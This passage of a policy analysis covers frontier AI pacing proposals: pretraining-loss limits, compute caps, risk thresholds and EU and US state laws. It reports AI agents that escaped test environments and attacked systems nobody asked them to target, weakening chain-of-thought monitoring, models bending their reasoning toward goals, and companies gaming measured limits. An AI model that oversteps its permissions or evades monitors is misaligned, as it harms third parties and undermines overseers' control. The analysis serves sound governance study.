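Anthropic at first saw no need to follow, saying in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

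Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. The policy did not require it either, although the announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and supporters who had once been its closest allies, so outside pressure may have contributed. Declaring the threshold met may also have contributed, by making it awkward for the company to continue as before.

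The delay poses a problem for the argument behind version 3.0. Within four months, two leading companies had slowed down without any assurance that their rivals would do the same, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two positions are consistent if a company can withstand a delay of six weeks but not one of a year. Anthropic called even six weeks very substantial. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, so the decision again depends on its own judgement.

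Anthropic also introduced one fixed number, a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research aimed at improving future models. Because dates are hard to dispute, this rule is easier to check than most of the framework. But Anthropic decides which models count, describes the wait as an experiment, and has not tied its length to any measure of risk.

### Assessors inside the companies

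Both companies have begun to let outsiders observe these decisions from inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI performs. A White House accord with the industry has since encouraged similar arrangements elsewhere.

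In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

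The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner reports to a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what it finds, and its staff are there because the company invited them. Their presence still makes it harder for a company to avoid declaring a threshold, since someone else has seen the evidence and may say so, as METR did about the July models.

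How much outside reviewers can say depends on the redactions. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's own conclusions depended on the missing material. That protects readers from a report that a company has quietly weakened, but they still can't check the figures, and Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Five days after the review appeared, the company declared that its research threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models.

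## Proposals to limit AI by a shared number

AI companies make some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do, and no company can solve this problem alone. In the autumn of 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. A shared limit requires a quantity that every company can measure the same way. Most proposals would limit something about the model or the work that goes into it, but an older idea is to limit the risk itself.

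### The case for slowing down

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wanted voluntary frameworks to become mandatory. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He believed that no lab understood its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

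Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models available. By 2026, he thought, there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In the essay, he proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product.

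None of the three steps included a figure, but Amodei's November sequel did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 84 days, and the proposed legal wait 12 to 18 months.

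Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so slowing AI development for that long would probably need an international agreement.

A waiting period is easy to check, but it ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has learned how to control the model by then.

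### What pretraining loss measures

In November Pachocki proposed a limit that would end only when researchers reached a stated goal. The limit would use pretraining loss, which measures the result of pretraining, the first of two main stages of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The second stage is reinforcement learning.

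Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the loss at that point is −ln *p*. Engineers average this over *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A model that gave the right token a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 at that point, and one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

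Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity tracks the source of most of AI's abilities. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because a better predictor needs fewer bits to record what comes next. On this view, pretraining produces a model's intelligence and later methods mostly put it to use.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of OpenAI's models' losses, which the company had not previously published. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

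| | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, and the numbers don't show which abilities will appear at which loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Pachocki admits not knowing what abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70.

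### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Further limits and milestones would follow.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has relied heavily on this method, but Pachocki had reported in September that it was becoming less dependable. One cause was better pretraining, which lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. This is a specific reason to limit how far loss falls, because one of the main ways of supervising a model weakens as loss falls.

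The proposal left out two things that a mechanical rule needs. Pachocki named a range in which to expect new abilities, but did not say that the first limit should lie there, and gave only an example of a milestone. OpenAI did not fill these gaps in a statement on 30 November, which named no figure and no enforcer. Several of its staff had already said that they were not making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*

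The idea still attracted support outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. One practical advantage of perplexity over tests of a finished model is that engineers can see the loss during pretraining, before the model has any tools to act with.

### Measuring and gaming the loss

Two companies can get different average losses per token from equally good models. Suppose both models have a total loss of 91 on the same passage. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average is 0.91. If the other's splits it into 130, the average is 0.70, which is inside Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

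Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. The choice of test text is a harder problem, because some text is easier to predict and a model may have already seen part of the test during training. A shared limit would therefore require everyone to use the same test, and someone trustworthy would have to keep it secret.

Until now companies have wanted their losses to be low, but a limit would give any company near it a reason to make its loss look higher. The company could omit from its training data a type of text that is common in the test but has little commercial value. Zach Stein-Perlman, who replied to Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise its loss while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but believes loss is harder to game than most other plausible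 measures.

Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect years of progress. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's models from that period, including ones far more capable than GPT-4.

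Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the measure more relevant. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not include gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift it by changing the mix of training or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining could push them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

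The first drawback is clearest in figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The figures compare losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Such an index, like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, puts many test results on a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
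| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose the companies had agreed in 2024 not to build models with a loss below 0.89. OpenAI could not have built GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but could have built the stronger o3, which stays above the limit and scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved with almost no change in loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

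The example is a decisive objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which also mentioned "other measurements". Pachocki did not specify which measurements would cover reinforcement learning.

Pachocki's September essay supports Kaplan's third point. It describes how a model that seems well aligned can learn to bend its reasoning to reach a goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. A company that had reached the loss limit would have a strong incentive to train its models this way.

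Caputo (2025) had raised the objection before this exchange in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, at a time when companies were turning to other methods.

### Alternatives to a loss limit

Kaplan would track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators. oaoage reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no mature science of alignment yet.

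Several measures would be harder for a company to game than one, but they can conflict. If a model is much more capable but no better at evading monitors, someone has to decide whether it may go ahead. The companies could agree in advance to stop if any one limit is exceeded, which would be a mechanical rule. If staff instead weigh the results case by case, the companies share data without being bound by a common limit.

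*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting an input instead. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then cap the share that goes to research on making models more capable. In one illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses more of its computing power to serve customers and do safety research.

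Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improving AI, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

Stein-Perlman prefers a compute cap to a loss limit. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep inventing better training methods and use them all as soon as the limit ended. A cap on research computing would also slow the invention of those methods. But the cap is a share of computing, so a company that doubles its computers can double its capability research and still spend only 15% on it. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research, and companies have good reason to call it something else.

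### Limits on the risk itself

These proposals all limit something that may lead to harm, whereas a risk threshold limits the harm directly, as the nuclear safety goals do. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the case for such thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a threshold might require that an AI system add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

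Proponents of a shared risk limit consider it more principled than a capability threshold. People can debate how much risk is acceptable without understanding the tests, and the same limit can apply to models with different abilities and safeguards. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less risky than a weaker one that anyone can download.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

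A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a limit on risk could set a capability threshold. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.2%. If society allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points, the model can raise each group's chance to no more than 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold should be the level of ability that produces that increase.

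The calculation is easy, but no experiment can measure such a small change in the success of a real attack. Evaluators would have to test how much the model helps with individual steps and then estimate the effect on the whole attack.

### A six-step estimate

In December 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a way to make such estimates. Their *Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has six steps:

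1. Describe a scenario in which AI contributes to harm.
2. Break it into quantities that someone can estimate, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a hacking test.
5. Estimate how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the results into an overall probability and amount of harm.

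The researchers applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how much AI systems with given test scores would help attackers. The researchers then ran many simulations with values drawn from the range of estimates, which produced a range of results. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective, and let attackers reach more targets.

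An invented ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, shows how the steps fit together. Without AI, 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. If experts estimate that a new model would raise the number of groups, the attacks per group and the success rate by 20% each, the expected damage rises to 120 × 12 × 0.06 × $200,000, or about $17.3 million.

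The model therefore adds $7.3 million a year, but this figure depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If each increase were 10% instead of 20%, the model would add $3.3 million, and at 30% it would add $12 million. With a limit of $5 million, the decision would depend on differences that experts could hardly be expected to judge.

Supporters can reply that a company rating a risk "low" is making the same guesses without showing them. A written model at least lets an outsider see which guess matters most and challenge it. Such models may be most useful for ranking dangers and comparing safeguards without trusting the total risk estimate, the use that survived the dispute over the *Reactor Safety Study*.

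### Thin data and a moving baseline

Papers published in 2026 on open problems in AI risk management raised doubts about the inputs to such a number. Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate because it happens often and leaves records of losses. Hardly any cases exist for estimating how often biological attacks would succeed with AI's help, and there are none of a model escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. Experts have to supply the missing figures, and a precise final result can hide how little evidence they had.

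Combining many experts' judgments cancels out some individual errors, but not an error they all share. Language models playing experts may share even more errors, since they were trained on much of the same text.

There is also disagreement about what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the extra risk from a model compared with a world in which the company doesn't release it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

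A good argument for using this measure is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if criminals can already download an equally capable one. But the baseline, which is the risk without the model, includes the risk from every model that other companies have already released, so it rises with each release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and regulators let each new model add up to 0.1 percentage points. After ten companies have each released a model that adds the full amount, the chance has doubled to 2%, although every company obeyed the rule. The eleventh company can then compare its model with a baseline of 2% instead of 1%.

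A fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, would prevent this. But it would become harder to estimate each year, because nobody can observe what crime or computer security would have been like without the AI released since then. It would also leave open how to divide the permitted increase among companies, a question that a limit on each model avoids.

### Choosing between what is checkable and what matters

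Pretraining loss would be the easier of the two to check. Two auditors given the same model and secret test should calculate the same figure, so a company could not dispute it by finding a more optimistic expert. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle calculate it, if the companies gave them the raw models and enough information about the training data to look for gaming.

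A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but two competent teams could estimate the same model's risk very differently. A year without a disaster would not show which team was right, particularly if both had put the chance of one below 1%.

Following the advice of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would mean using a risk limit to decide where to set the checkable limit. For loss, that would require estimating how much the danger grows as a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. Pachocki gives a reason to expect new abilities and weaker monitoring, but no such estimate. A limit at 0.70 could make every company stop at the same point and examine its models, but deciding whether it was safe to continue would depend on the examination, not the number.

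## What regulators require of AI developers

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models. Almost all the numbers in these laws are used to define which developers and models are covered. None limits how much risk a developer may take or how capable a model may become. Virginia used eligibility rules to choose which offenders to score, and a cut-off to choose which of them to recommend for an alternative punishment. AI laws also have eligibility rules, but they let each developer choose its own cut-off.

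### Counting training compute

Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

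For ordinary pretraining, engineers estimate the number as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, two to predict the token and four to learn from the result. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The total can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the same total in about 69 days. This model would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

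SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial data. The total without the artificial data is 8 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold, but including it would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above.

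Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Auditors can check it against chips and electricity bills. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which can't afford such large runs. The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. The European figure was close to outside estimates of what GPT-4 had used. Both thresholds applied to a small group of companies, but no one had shown that models become dangerous at either level.

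The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold works like a binding cut-off, so SB 53 does not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is.

### Claude models below the line

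In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures. McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

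Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that the disclosure, which says "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic remains a covered developer, because California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained at least one model above that threshold. But the law requires a published report only for each new model above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a very capable smaller model without one. Neither California's law nor New York's would cover a rival whose models all stayed below 10²⁶.

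Kaplan expects this to become easier. According to 机器之心, he wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, because better methods now account for so much of the progress. If such methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below even the European threshold.

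Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for American laws to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. This tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress at the same assumed rate. backslashN describes a wider problem, which is that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, while developers outside those clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models.

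In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. A law could also select companies by size. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would have selected companies by their valuation, fundraising or spending, combined with a capability threshold chosen by a new state commission. That threshold would have determined only which companies the commission regulated.

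### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

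The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer normally works through these steps:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. Explain how the tiers will show whether the risk is acceptable.
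3. Test the model and compare the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards or hold the model back.

Suppose a developer defines its highest hacking tier as solving 50% of a set of difficult tasks, and says it will not release a model in that tier. A new model solves 42%. The developer must decide whether eight percentage points is a wide enough margin, since a better test might show that the model can solve more. The Code requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, the 50% threshold or the tasks.

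The Code therefore calls for something close to a mechanical rule and lets the developer set the cut-off. The developer may use estimates of probability and harm in its tiers, but it can satisfy the Code with capability thresholds alone.

### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

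Under these powers, the developer doesn't necessarily make the final decision about what risk is acceptable. The Commission could decide that a company's tiers are too lenient to meet the Act. It would then have to defend its own view of what is strict enough, without a number in the law to support it.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

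Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches this far, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had planned trials in mind. An accidental break-in at another company is hard to place in either category. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate the release of a model but has much less power over the tests in which the escapes happened.

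### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A narrower and less strict law, SB 53, followed and has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining which thresholds they use, how they test for them and what safeguards they apply.

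SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm a single incident could cause, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no probability above which such a risk becomes unacceptable, whereas the nuclear safety goals limit the chance of harm. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

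The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly lists changes the bill's sponsors made to satisfy opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### How the Californian law is working

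*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), judges California's SB 53 mainly by the evidence the law produces. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The report considers this a critical first step. It also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to settle which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

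The July breach of Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting rules, which cover a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach hurt nobody. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that has just suffered a scandal has a reason to support stricter rules, particularly if they also bind its rivals.

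In September, two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies' November recommendations went well beyond SB 53. They proposed that the state set baseline standards, that independent testers check models throughout development, and that officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

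### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature came closer to setting a safety standard. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This test relied on judgement rather than a numerical threshold, but it would have let a court overrule the developer's assessment of the risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, with a published framework as its central requirement. The act applies from January 2027. Developers must still report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these deadlines with those in the EU Code, which also vary with the severity of the incident.

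### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no means of enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

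The companies added dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for technical controls on safety |
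| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check compliance |

Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. It is much harder to judge whether the audit is meaningful, because each company writes the standards that its auditor will apply. The auditors will start work before those standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

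The European and American arrangements differ most in who can challenge a developer's criteria and in what a breach could cost:

| | Who is covered | Who sets the safety criteria | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | The developer, but the Commission can object | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; framework duty only if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | $1 million per violation |
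| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six signatories | The developer | None |

### Why regulators leave the criteria to companies

Developers have most of the technical knowledge and nearly all of the data. Singer and colleagues say the government faces an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early could entrench rules that don't work and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request, first set out this approach under the name "trust but verify".

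In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. The compute threshold, the firmest number in these laws, supports his argument because capable models were already falling below it within about three years of its first appearance.

The NRC also kept uncertain risk estimates out of licensing, but it could rely on its own detailed engineering rules. AI regulators have left out the risk limit without having comparable rules.

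Industry lobbying helped shape SB 53, and Trump opposes new federal legislation. According to Moses, a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's, so a binding safety standard would probably face challenges from both the federal government and the companies. Expert opinion is not wholly independent of the industry. *Trust but Verify* had a writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

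### The case for a fixed limit

SB 53 lets a company change its own criteria when they become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its implied promise to pause without anyone's permission. If the limit had been fixed in law, Anthropic would have had to persuade legislators or an agency to change it first.

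Fixed limits are also harder to argue around. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept that a company could game a limit on pretraining loss, but they think this would be harder than gaming a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit involves a concrete measurement. They would prefer other ways of slowing AI development, but would include a loss limit among several measures.

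The main objection to a fixed number is that it goes out of date. In early December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement, and that the state's emergency services office would revise the caps every quarter to keep them current.

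The bill would let a public body limit AI development itself with a numerical cap. It would also require independent verification of monthly safety reports. Officials would need judgement to set each new cap, but the same cap would then apply to every covered company. They would still have to define which research counts as self-improvement. The similar proposal by Larsen and Dean has the same problem.

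### Liability for a published promise

California's SB 53 legally requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty against a developer that fails to do so. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading claim about its compliance, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

When the state can penalize AI developers for breaking their own safety promises, developers have an incentive to promise less. For example, one company might promise to stop training if a model solves more than half of a hacking test, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" if risks become "significant". If both build a model that solves 60% and continue training it, the Attorney General could prove the first company's breach with a single test result, but would have to argue about what "appropriate" and "significant"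 mean to make a case against the second. The first company therefore takes on more legal risk, even though it gave the public more useful information.

Published promises can also be used in lawsuits under other laws. SB 53 doesn't let private citizens sue over a framework, but someone harmed by a model could cite the framework as evidence that the company knew of a danger and had considered a particular precaution reasonable. American courts often admit a company's internal policies as evidence of negligence without treating them as the legal standard, and they handle medical decision rules in much the same way. Investors misled by the promises can also sue.

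Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, based partly on California's computer-crime law. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

The evidence that liability has made promises vaguer is mixed. Anthropic removed the implied pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some commitments depend on what their rivals did before the law passed. SB 53's fines are also too small to explain much by themselves, since a $1 million penalty is minor for a company with billions in revenue. An investor lawsuit or a European fine could cost far more.

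Companies can also separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might still mislead the public or investors, but it is less clear that doing so would violate the legal duty to follow the framework.

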